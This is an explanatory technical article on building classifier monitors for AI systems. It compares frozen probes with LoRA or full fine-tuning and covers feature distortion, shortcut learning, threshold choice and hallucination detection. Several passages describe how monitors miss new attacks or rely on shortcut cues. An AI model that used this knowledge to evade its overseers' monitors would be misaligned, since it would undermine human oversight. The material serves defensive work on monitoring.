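# Freezing or fine-tuning the backbone when building monitors for AI systems

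## What does it mean to freeze or adapt a monitor's backbone?

A monitor is a classifier that flags harmful or unwanted inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system. Developers run monitors beside chatbots and other AI models to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, attempts to get round a model's safety training (jailbreaks), and invented facts in its answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they added a separate check to Google's Gemini models because training the model itself to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough.

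Most builders start with a pretrained language model, which becomes the monitor's backbone, because its training on large amounts of text has already produced internal features that track what a passage is about. They then add a head, a small final layer that turns the backbone's output into a score. The backbone is frozen if the builder trains only the head and keeps the backbone's weights (the numbers that training sets) fixed. It is adapted if the builder also trains some or all of those weights, or inserts trained additions among them.

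### From text to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical layer as having an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each vector separately. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. For a text of T tokens, a model with L layers and vectors of d numbers produces L × T × d numbers. In many models with about eight billion parameters, d is 4,096. After the last layer, the model's output head converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

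The simplest monitor takes one activation vector h and computes

sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of d trained numbers, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a single trained offset. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88, and −2 to 0.12. The list w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. A monitor of this form on a frozen backbone is a linear probe. To train one, the builder collects activations for labelled examples and adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

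A text has many tokens, so the builder also needs a rule for combining them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several: averaging over all tokens, taking the highest token score, using the last token alone, or taking the highest average over a sliding window. The choice matters on long inputs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that the dangerous part of a long prompt may be a tiny fraction of it, so averaging dilutes the signal. They used the peak of a running average of the token scores.

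The choice of layer is less settled. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attached their head about 95% of the way up the model. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, avoided choosing a single layer by training a head that weighs all the layers.

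### From a linear probe to full fine-tuning

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,097 trained numbers (4,096 in w, plus b). It works only as well as a single direction can separate harmful from harmless text. If one direction doesn't separate them well enough, the builder can use a more flexible head and still keep the backbone frozen. An MLP probe passes the activations through a small network before scoring them. An attention probe learns two vectors, q and v. It gives token j a score v·h_j and a weight proportional to e^(q·h_j), then takes the weighted average of the scores, so each token's weight depends on its content.

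Such heads can be large. On Llama-3.2-3B, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained heads ranging from about 3,000 parameters to 35 million. All of them are still probes because their input activations come from the unmodified model. The builder can therefore compute the activations once, store them, and train many heads on the stored copy. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried roughly 100 configurations per dataset this way, which they say would be prohibitive when fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters. However, a probe can use only the information in the activations, so training the head can't recover a distinction that the backbone discarded several layers earlier.

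Changing the backbone removes that limit. The most contained way is to retrain only the last few layers, as Cunningham and colleagues did for some of their monitors. Those layers can then build new features from the outputs of the earlier, fixed layers.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes a small change at many depths instead. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. For a matrix W, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021) leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that the layer uses

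W + (α/r)·BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. The rank r is small, such as 8 or 16, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so at the first step of training the network computes the same outputs as before.

W holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, less than 1% as many, but the update can act along at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a pretrained model to a new task needs little more. The total for a full monitor depends on how many matrices have adapters. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, put rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of a 400-million-parameter model and trained 8.1 million numbers, about 2% of the model's size.

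Full fine-tuning trains every weight. It allows the largest changes but requires the most computing resources for training and storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report that each fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 gigabytes, compared with 35 megabytes for a set of rank-4 adapters.

A monitor's backbone is adapted if training changes the activations that reach the head. LoRA changes them, so a LoRA monitor has an adapted backbone, even though writers on LoRA often call the backbone frozen because W itself never changes. The number of trained parameters doesn't determine whether a backbone is adapted. Meyoyan and Del Corro's largest probe has 35 million and leaves the backbone unchanged. The LoRA adapters that Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues trained on the same Llama model in *LoRA-Guard* (2024) have only about 9 million.

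If the backbone can be trained, the builder can also drop the separate head and train the model to write its verdict as a word. Cunningham and colleagues taught their partly retrained models to complete a prompt with "harmful" or "not". Alderete and colleagues explain that with a new head, the backbone only has to make the two classes separable, whereas a written verdict requires changing the backbone until the model's existing output layer puts its probability on the right word, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

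### Whose activations, and whether to train them

Choosing which model serves as the backbone is a separate decision from whether to train it, though discussions of monitors often conflate the two. A monitor can use the activations of the monitored model, which has to compute them anyway to produce its answer, or it can pass the same text through a separate model. Reusing the monitored model's activations adds almost no computation if the head is a simple probe. A separate model needs its own computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%.

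A monitor's backbone can be the monitored model itself or a separate model, and a builder can freeze or train either one. Real systems exist for all four combinations. Kramár and colleagues' probes use Gemini's activations and leave Gemini unchanged. LoRA-Guard, from Samsung, also works inside the monitored chat model but trains adapters there. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) froze an off-the-shelf embedding model, which maps a whole text to one vector, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the vectors. *Rapid Response* (2024) includes a detector of the same kind that uses logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses separate classifiers fine-tuned from Claude models. A separate language model fine-tuned to label text as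 safe or unsafe is usually called a guard model.

| Backbone | Weights frozen | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored model itself | Kramár and colleagues: probes on Gemini's activations | Elesedy and colleagues: LoRA adapters inside a Llama chat model |
| A separate model | Galinkin and Sablotny: random forest on text embeddings | *Constitutional Classifiers++*: classifiers fine-tuned from Claude |

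Many published comparisons change both factors in this table at once. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on a large model with smaller models fine-tuned as classifiers. The backbones differed in size as well as in whether they had been fine-tuned, so either difference could explain a win for the probe. Galinkin and Sablotny's best detector beat three fine-tuned public detectors on two of three test sets, but its backbone, head and training data all differed from those of the public detectors. As future work, they proposed a cleaner experiment that would train the same model once with its embedding layers frozen and once end to end.

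### Side effects on the monitored model

Unlike the other three combinations, training the monitored model's weights risks changing the answers that users see. The same weights produce both those answers and the activations that the monitor uses, and an objective that rewards only correct flags does not penalize changes to the answers.

Obeso and colleagues measured how training LoRA adapters to detect invented names, dates and citations affected Llama-3.1-8B. With no restraint on the adapters, an AI judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in 35.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When they added a sufficiently strong penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, the figures rose to 52.8% and 71.2%. Cunningham and colleagues mention that adapting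 a model also makes it harder to patch and adds another component to its already complex training. A penalty would not remove these drawbacks.

Branching lets a monitor use retrained layers without changing the monitored model's answer. The model runs as usual up to some layer, and the activations from that layer then feed two sets of upper layers. The original layers, left unchanged, generate the answer, while a retrained copy of them produces the monitor's verdict. The added compute is roughly that of running the copied layers, which is small if only one layer is copied.

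A switchable adapter also preserves the original chat model. LoRA-Guard keeps its adapters separate from the chat model's weights and turns them on only to check a text. Turning them off restores the original model exactly. This approach saves a great deal of memory compared with running a second model, but it saves much less computation. The adapted weights produce different activations from the first adapted layer upwards, so the text has to go through the network again.

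Greenewald and colleagues at IBM designed a variant that avoids most of this repeated work. Their adapter turns on only at a short trigger sequence placed after the text. Everything the model computed before the trigger is identical with and without the adapter, so the checking step can reuse it. In their timings, this step ran up to 35 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. The adapted weights act on only a few tokens, and they found that the adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to do well.

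### Error rates when harm is rare

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any example that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of harmful examples flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless examples flagged. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increases it. The threshold in use and the two rates it produces are the monitor's operating point.

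Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so small differences in a monitor's false positive rate have a large effect on its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision is about 8%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, and its precision drops below 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

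How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag blocks a user, 10,000 wrongful refusals in a million may be too many. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its systems at a refusal rate of 0.1% on a collection of real chatbot conversations. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second monitor that uses more compute, which is called a cascade, then passing on 1% of traffic adds little compute.

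An operating point also depends on the data used to measure it. Galinkin and Sablotny's best detector flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts and missed 22% of jailbreaks in their own test set. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, it flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts but missed 81% of jailbreaks.

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. Every part of the curve counts equally, so false positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A monitor could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch nothing at any false positive rate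 under 1%, which would make it useless for the service in the example. A real example is less extreme. On Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers but caught only 72% of invented details even at a false positive rate of 10%. Because of this problem, Cunningham and colleagues computed the area with false positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

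## Why might fine-tuning damage the features a monitor relies on?

Fine-tuning a monitor's backbone lets it build features that the original model lacked, but it can also damage features that already worked. This damage is easy to miss because accuracy on new examples from the training sources (in distribution) can rise while accuracy on examples from other sources (out of distribution) falls. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attribute this to what they call feature distortion. On their account, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not the features of other inputs. The head then fits the changed features and makes errors on the unchanged ones.

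### How distortion arises

Kumar and colleagues studied a network simple enough for proofs:

f(x) = v·Bx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B represents the backbone and turns x into k features, with k smaller than d. The head v combines those features into one output. Probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both v and B, usually with v starting at random values or zero.

If the loss on a training example is the squared error (v·Bx − y)², its gradient with respect to B is

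2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

This is a k by d matrix built from the error, the head and the training input. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of it from B. If another input u is perpendicular to x, then x·u = 0. The step changes u's features, Bu, by a multiple of v(x·u), so they stay the same. Training changes B only in directions that occur in the training data, so if u is perpendicular to every training input, its features never change.

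The head has no such restriction, because the same v multiplies the features of every input. Fine-tuning adjusts both v and B to fit the labels. If B grows in the training directions, v doesn't have to grow as much, and it ends up too small for the directions in which B stayed the same.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose the true rule is y = x1 + x2 and pretraining has produced exactly the right feature, B = (b1, b2) = (1, 1). The only training input is (1, 0), with label 1, so x2 doesn't affect training. The head is a single number v, so the network's weights on x1 and x2 are v·b1 and v·b2.

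A probe keeps B at (1, 1), so only v = 1 fits the label. The resulting weights are (1, 1), which give the correct output for every input.

Fine-tuning can fit the label with any v and b1 whose product is 1, and the starting point determines which pair it reaches. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, v changes at the rate −2e·b1 and b1 at the rate −2e·v, where e is the error v·b1 − 1. Both v² and b1² therefore change at the rate −4e·v·b1, so the difference v² − b1² stays constant.

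If the head starts at 0, that difference stays at −1 throughout training. Together with v·b1 = 1, this gives v = 0.786 and b1 = 1.272. Since b2 is still 1, the final weights are (1, 0.786). The network gives the correct output for its training input but predicts 0.786 for the input (0, 1), where the true answer is 1.

| Training | Final v | Final B | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (B frozen) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
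| Fine-tuning, v starts at 0 | 0.786 | (1.272, 1) | (1, 0.786) |
| Fine-tuning, v starts at 2 | 1.817 | (0.550, 1) | (1, 1.817) |
| Fine-tuning, v starts at 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Stopping early would not help, because the weight on x2, which equals v, never reaches 1 during training. It rises from 0 to 0.786 in the first case and falls from 2 to 1.817 when v starts at 2.

The last row of the table shows the idea behind LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning), which trains the head on frozen features first and then trains everything. A head that starts at the probe's solution already fits the label, so e is zero and neither v nor B moves. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids distortion only for perfect pretrained features, where the second stage changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains after probing, so B moves. They expected LP-FT to do less harm than fine-tuning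 from a random head, but couldn't prove an upper limit on the resulting error.

Fine-tuning's advantage in distribution also comes from imperfect features. Suppose pretraining had produced B = (1, 0.5), and the training set contained both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe can only rescale B, so its best fit has weights (1.2, 0.6), which are wrong for both inputs, whereas fine-tuning can reach (1, 1).

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on fine-tuning's out-of-distribution error L that holds at every moment of training:

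√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here w is the true list of weights, and σ measures how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the pretrained features with the directions missing from training, and cos θ is zero if some feature has no component in those directions. The quantity φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and LP-FT works by reducing φ. The error in the pretrained features is ε.

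Worse features (a larger ε) weaken the bound because two errors can cancel. In the example where B = (1, 0.5) and training uses only (1, 0), a probe ends at (1, 0.5). Fine-tuning from a head of 2 ends at (1, 0.909), which is closer to the truth by luck.

### The evidence from image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on pretrained image networks. They trained on one kind of image and tested on another. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, or trained on black bears and sloth bears and tested on brown bears and polar bears. Across ten such shifts, fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than probing in distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) and 7 points less accurate out of distribution (59.3% against 66.2%). LP-FT beat both methods on average, with 85.7% in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution.

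Three of the ten shifts account for most of probing's 7-point average lead. Probing led by 24 points on DomainNet, the dataset with sketches, and by about 18 points on each of two variants of the ImageNet photo collection. Over the other seven shifts, its lead averaged only about 1 point.

Fine-tuning beat probing in two situations, both of which the theory predicts. The first was when the shift was small. Fine-tuning scored 92.3% against probing's 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and 71.5% against 69.7% on ImageNetV2. Researchers built each of these datasets to copy an earlier one as closely as possible. The second was when the pretrained features were weaker. On the animal task, Kumar and colleagues swapped in an older backbone that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then scored 71% out of distribution and probing 66%, whereas with the better backbone probing had led by 82% to 78%.

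The experiments also supported its prediction about early stopping. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and probing averaged 67.1%.

Direct measurements of feature movement match the linear model less closely. In that model, fine-tuning doesn't move the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data. On the animal task, however, it moved the features of out-of-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0167, which is 89% of the 0.0188 for in-distribution images. On satellite images, the out-of-distribution features moved further than the in-distribution ones. Pictures from a new source share much of their content with the training pictures, so fine-tuning moves their features too. Any distortion in a real network is therefore a matter of degree, and an average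 distance doesn't show whether the two groups moved in compatible directions.

LP-FT reduced the movement, as predicted. Kumar and colleagues report a 10- to 100-fold reduction, though their figures for DomainNet imply a reduction of about 1,000-fold.

### Shortcuts, a different way to fail

Distortion concerns directions that are missing from the training data. Fine-tuning can also learn a shortcut from the data that is present, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but not in use. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, argued that adaptation methods must address both problems. They joined photographs of objects to handwritten digits. The object determined the label, but in training the digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They tested the networks on objects from a new source,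 paired with random digits.

At a 95% match, LP-FT scored 84% on this test, probing 79% and fine-tuning 60%. At 100%, probing scored 77%, LP-FT 75% and fine-tuning 27%. All three had scored at least 97% on images where the digit still matched, so a builder could not have told from ordinary test results that the fine-tuned network relied mostly on the digits.

Freezing didn't fully protect the networks. Probing on the new source scored 92% to 95% when the digits matched, and 12 to 18 points lower when they were random. A probe can use any shortcut that the backbone already represents. This backbone had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it presumably had better features for objects than for handwritten digits. A language model's features for formatting or writing style may be just as good as its features for harmful intent, in which case freezing would offer less protection.

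Shortcuts may also explain part of the evidence for distortion. Kumar and colleagues found the largest gap on DomainNet. On the same dataset, Trivedi and colleagues found that fine-tuning reached high training accuracy but only 76% accuracy on new sketches, compared with 89% for probing. New sketches are in distribution, so missing directions are an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues suspected shortcuts. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggested that the training set of about 20,000 images might be too small.

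The two groups also got opposite results on a shift they both tested. Both used the same type of backbone, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Kumar and colleagues found that probing beat fine-tuning on the STL dataset, 85% to 82%. Trivedi and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, scoring at least 85% against 82% for probing. When the gap is small, details of training can evidently determine which method does better.

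LP-FT had the best average rank in Trivedi and colleagues' tests, but fine-tuning ranked higher for resisting deliberately altered images and for giving realistic probabilities on out-of-distribution data.

### LP-FT in language models

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis to transformers. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) method treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. In this approximation, the change in an input's features is a sum over the training examples. Each term is the product of the head, the current error on the training example, and a measure of how similarly the features of the input and the training example respond to a change in the weights. Probing first makes the errors smaller, which is Kumar and colleagues' explanation for LP-FT.

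Tomihari and Sato added a second reason, the size of the head. If the head is c times larger, a training step changes the features c times as much. Those changes then pass through the larger head, so they change the output c² times as much. The network can therefore reach a given output with 1/c as much change to its features.

Probing with a cross-entropy loss increases the head's norm (the overall size of its weights). On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the norm rose from about 1 to 120. Full fine-tuning from a fresh head moved the features by 19.4 on average, while fine-tuning from the probed head (LP-FT) moved them by 2.3.

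A larger head makes the model's probabilities overconfident. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 points after LP-FT and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points. In a two-class monitor, this correction preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, but the builder has to reset any threshold.

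They also showed that, in the linear model and for one pass over the data, LoRA's training dynamics are likely to be close to those of full fine-tuning, apart from a scaling factor on the part that comes from feature changes. Low rank alone therefore doesn't protect a LoRA monitor from feature distortion.

The accuracy results support the theory less than the feature measurements do. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base, a language model much smaller than the backbones of most current monitors, to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews. They tested it on three other sentiment datasets.

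| Method | Amazon (in distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning beat probing on all three shifts. LP-FT averaged less than 1 point above fine-tuning on them, which is within the variation between runs. LoRA from a fresh head had the best out-of-distribution average, about 58%. Training a probe first lowered that to about 55%, even though it cut feature movement to roughly a third or less. In this experiment, moving the features less did not reliably make the classifier more accurate on new data.

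One likely reason is that RoBERTa's frozen features weren't good enough for these tasks. On the sentence-implication test, probing scored 58% and fine-tuning 75%. The theorem predicts an advantage for probing only when the features are good, so these results don't contradict it, but they do show that a language model's features can fail to meet that condition.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) is a theoretical study of fine-tuning on a task that needs a feature pretraining never supplied. It analyzes a small nonlinear network that already has all the other features it needs, plus a spare unit with tiny weights. The paper assumes that the head trains infinitely faster than the layer below, so the head always has the best weights for the current features. A unit's direction turns at a rate inversely proportional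 to the square of its weights' size, so the spare unit turns quickly while the pretrained ones hardly move. The spare unit learns the missing feature, and the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of features already learned.

LP-FT falls short in this setting. While the new feature is missing, the best available head compensates by putting the wrong weights on the old features. LP-FT starts fine-tuning from that head, whereas a fast head keeps readjusting as the new feature forms. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features and a single missing feature, so it doesn't establish that fast heads are better for monitors. Kumar and colleagues made only one practical comparison, on the animal task. A head learning rate ten times higher raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, while LP-FT reached 82.6%.

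Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) report in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that the outcome also depends on the size of the weights before pretraining. In their simplified linear networks, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let fine-tuning reuse pretrained features and refine them at the same time. A builder who starts from a finished backbone can't change those initial weights, but can choose the scale of a new head. In their formula, if that head is uniform and very large, pretraining has little influence on which features fine-tuning favours. A head that is large because of probing is different because it already favours the useful features.

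### Do the theorem's conditions hold for a monitor?

The theorem's most demanding condition is that the pretrained features are good, meaning that a single linear head on the frozen backbone is nearly right on both the training data and the inputs the monitor later receives. If a probe fits its own training sources badly, the condition fails, but a good fit doesn't show that the condition holds, because the same head may not work on new attacks.

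*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) illustrates how well ordinary fine-tuning can hide poor features. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

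The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and their median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the features during fine-tuning, models with poor features could no longer fit even the training task well. In-distribution accuracy then ranged from 10% to 86% and better predicted performance on the mixed test. By the same logic, a builder should treat a badly fitting probe as a warning about the backbone. Full fine-tuning may remove that warning without fixing the problem.

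Fine-tuning also failed to repair poor features in models that had never seen the two groups of cities together in pretraining. Fine-tuning these models on the missing relations mixed up their two internal maps without joining them, and none of 25 runs did better on the mixed test than models that fail to generalize.

Yang and Park also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on questions that require combining two facts. With the worst of ten 160-million-parameter models, limiting feature change raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 22% to between 24% and 29%. With the 410-million-parameter version, limiting change helped in 12 of 18 settings. Too strict a limit hurt even the city models that had good features. These results support Kumar and colleagues' claim that feature change can be harmful, but the models are small, and answering questions is a different task from monitoring.

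The theorem also requires a large shift between training and use. Much of a monitor's traffic may resemble the training data, and for that part CIFAR-10.1, where fine-tuning won, is the closer analogy. New kinds of attack are a larger shift. *Latent Undertow* (2026) simulated such shifts by training probes on 28 datasets of prompts and testing them on a 29th, for each dataset in turn. The ranking of probe designs changed with the held-out dataset, so one method can't be expected to win on all out-of-distribution data. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for systems that identify how fine-tuning has changed another model's behaviour. A probe on fixed representations did better than the study's main trained reader in one out-of-distribution setting and worse in two.

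The last condition is that the training data leave some directions unused, which in the theorem means that the input has more dimensions than the data span. Whether a monitor meets this condition depends on what counts as the input. The benchmark in *Latent Undertow* has 168,440 prompts and uses Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. If B were a single linear layer on top of those activations, that many varied prompts would almost certainly cover every direction, so no feature would stay exactly the same. Some directions would still be much rarer than others, and B would change more slowly along them.

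The tangent-kernel view gives the opposite answer, because each prompt supplies one direction in the space of trained weights. Full fine-tuning of this model trains about 8 billion weights, so 168,440 prompts leave nearly all directions unused. Even a LoRA adapter with a few million trained weights has far more directions than the prompts can cover. This view is closer to how builders fine-tune monitors, but Kumar and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it, and they named the extension as future work.

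## What does a monitor gain when its backbone is adapted?

Adapting a monitor's backbone can improve detection even if the original activations already contain all the information the monitor needs. A linear probe may not be able to use that information in its original form, and training can rearrange it so that the probe can. When researchers train the same monitor with and without changes to the backbone, the adapted version usually does better on data like its training set. Its advantage on other data is less reliable, and training the backbone for a task other than detection may bring no advantage.

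### Information that a linear probe can't use

Suppose a monitor has to flag false statements. One feature of the activations, a, is 1 if a statement affirms a claim and 0 if it denies the claim. Another feature, b, is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The statement is false exactly when a and b differ. If the four combinations are equally common, every linear score w₁a + w₂b has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A network that also computes the product ab can separate false statements from true ones, because a + b − 2ab is 1 for every false statement and 0 for every true one.

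In Shannon's information theory, processing data can never add information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the limits of whatever uses the data, such as a linear classifier. By this measure, computation can create information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes a similar point about the language model BERT, whose representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful to the models built on them. Adapting a backbone makes the information in its representations still easier to use for one particular task.

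A head with a hidden layer could also compute ab from frozen activations, so the example alone doesn't justify training the backbone. But unlike a head that receives one token's vector from one layer, adapters in the lower layers can change what attention brings into that vector from earlier tokens, and can preserve details that later layers would otherwise discard.

### The same probe with and without LoRA

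Obeso and colleagues tested adaptation by training the same linear head on the same model, first with the backbone frozen and then with LoRA adapters in every layer before the head. The monitor estimates the chance that each token in a long answer belongs to a hallucinated entity, their term for an invented name, date, citation or similar detail.

To label the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet extracted entities from the models' answers and checked them by web search. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it or provided too little evidence for it. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also tested the labelling procedure on rephrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. It caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

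The labels cover whole phrases, although the error may lie in one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

(1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss is the cross-entropy at every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside a labelled entity. The span loss applies cross-entropy only to the highest-scoring token in each entity. This trains the monitor to give at least one token in a hallucinated entity a high score and every token in a supported entity a low score. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the monitor learns from every token at first and later mainly from the most informative ones.

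The table gives the results for two Llama models. The last two columns show the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test set | Model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Caught, linear | Caught, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| | 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58.4% | 68.0% |
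| | 70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| | 70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| | 70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

On LongFact, LoRA raised AUROC by about 0.04 for both models. The adapted 8B monitor scored higher than the linear probe on the 70B model, although each was tested on its own model's answers. LoRA also helped when there was less training data. Obeso and colleagues trained the Llama monitors on about 25,000 answers, but used only 2,000 for each of three other models. On those models, LoRA raised LongFact AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06.

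The training data included LongFact and TriviaQA prompts but nothing from HealthBench or MATH. HealthBench keeps the same task but changes the subject to medicine, and the gain from LoRA was as large there as on LongFact. MATH is a bigger change, because the monitor has to classify whole solutions by whether they reach the right answer. The 8B model kept its full gain. With the 70B model, the AUROC gain shrank to 0.011 and the share of wrong solutions caught fell by 4 points. Obeso and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, so the fall may be noise, but the results give little sign that LoRA helped the larger model on MATH.

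Claude labelled both the training and test answers for LongFact and HealthBench, so a monitor with more trainable weights could score higher on those datasets by learning Claude's labelling mistakes. On MATH, an AI judge made a simpler decision, marking only the final answer as right or wrong. The 8B monitor gained as much there as elsewhere, so copied mistakes are unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

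Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination. The trained models did only marginally better than the untrained ones, whose AUROC on long answers was between 0.58 and 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts or training data might have helped. Still, the result suggests that much of the LoRA monitor's success depends on its token-level labels and separate head, not just on training the weights.

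### Could a better head on a frozen backbone do as well?

If the gain from LoRA comes only from nonlinear combinations like ab, a small neural network on frozen activations should produce a similar gain without changing the model. Liang and Wang (2025) report such a gain in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. They trained linear and MLP probes on a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the LongFact data from Obeso and colleagues. AUROC was 0.902 with the linear probe and 0.953 with the MLP, a larger gain than LoRA produced on the Llama models.

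There are reasons to doubt this figure. For each probe, Liang and Wang report AUROC and accuracy values that are identical to four decimal places, although the two are different quantities. The share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%, a much smaller improvement than the AUROC figures suggest.

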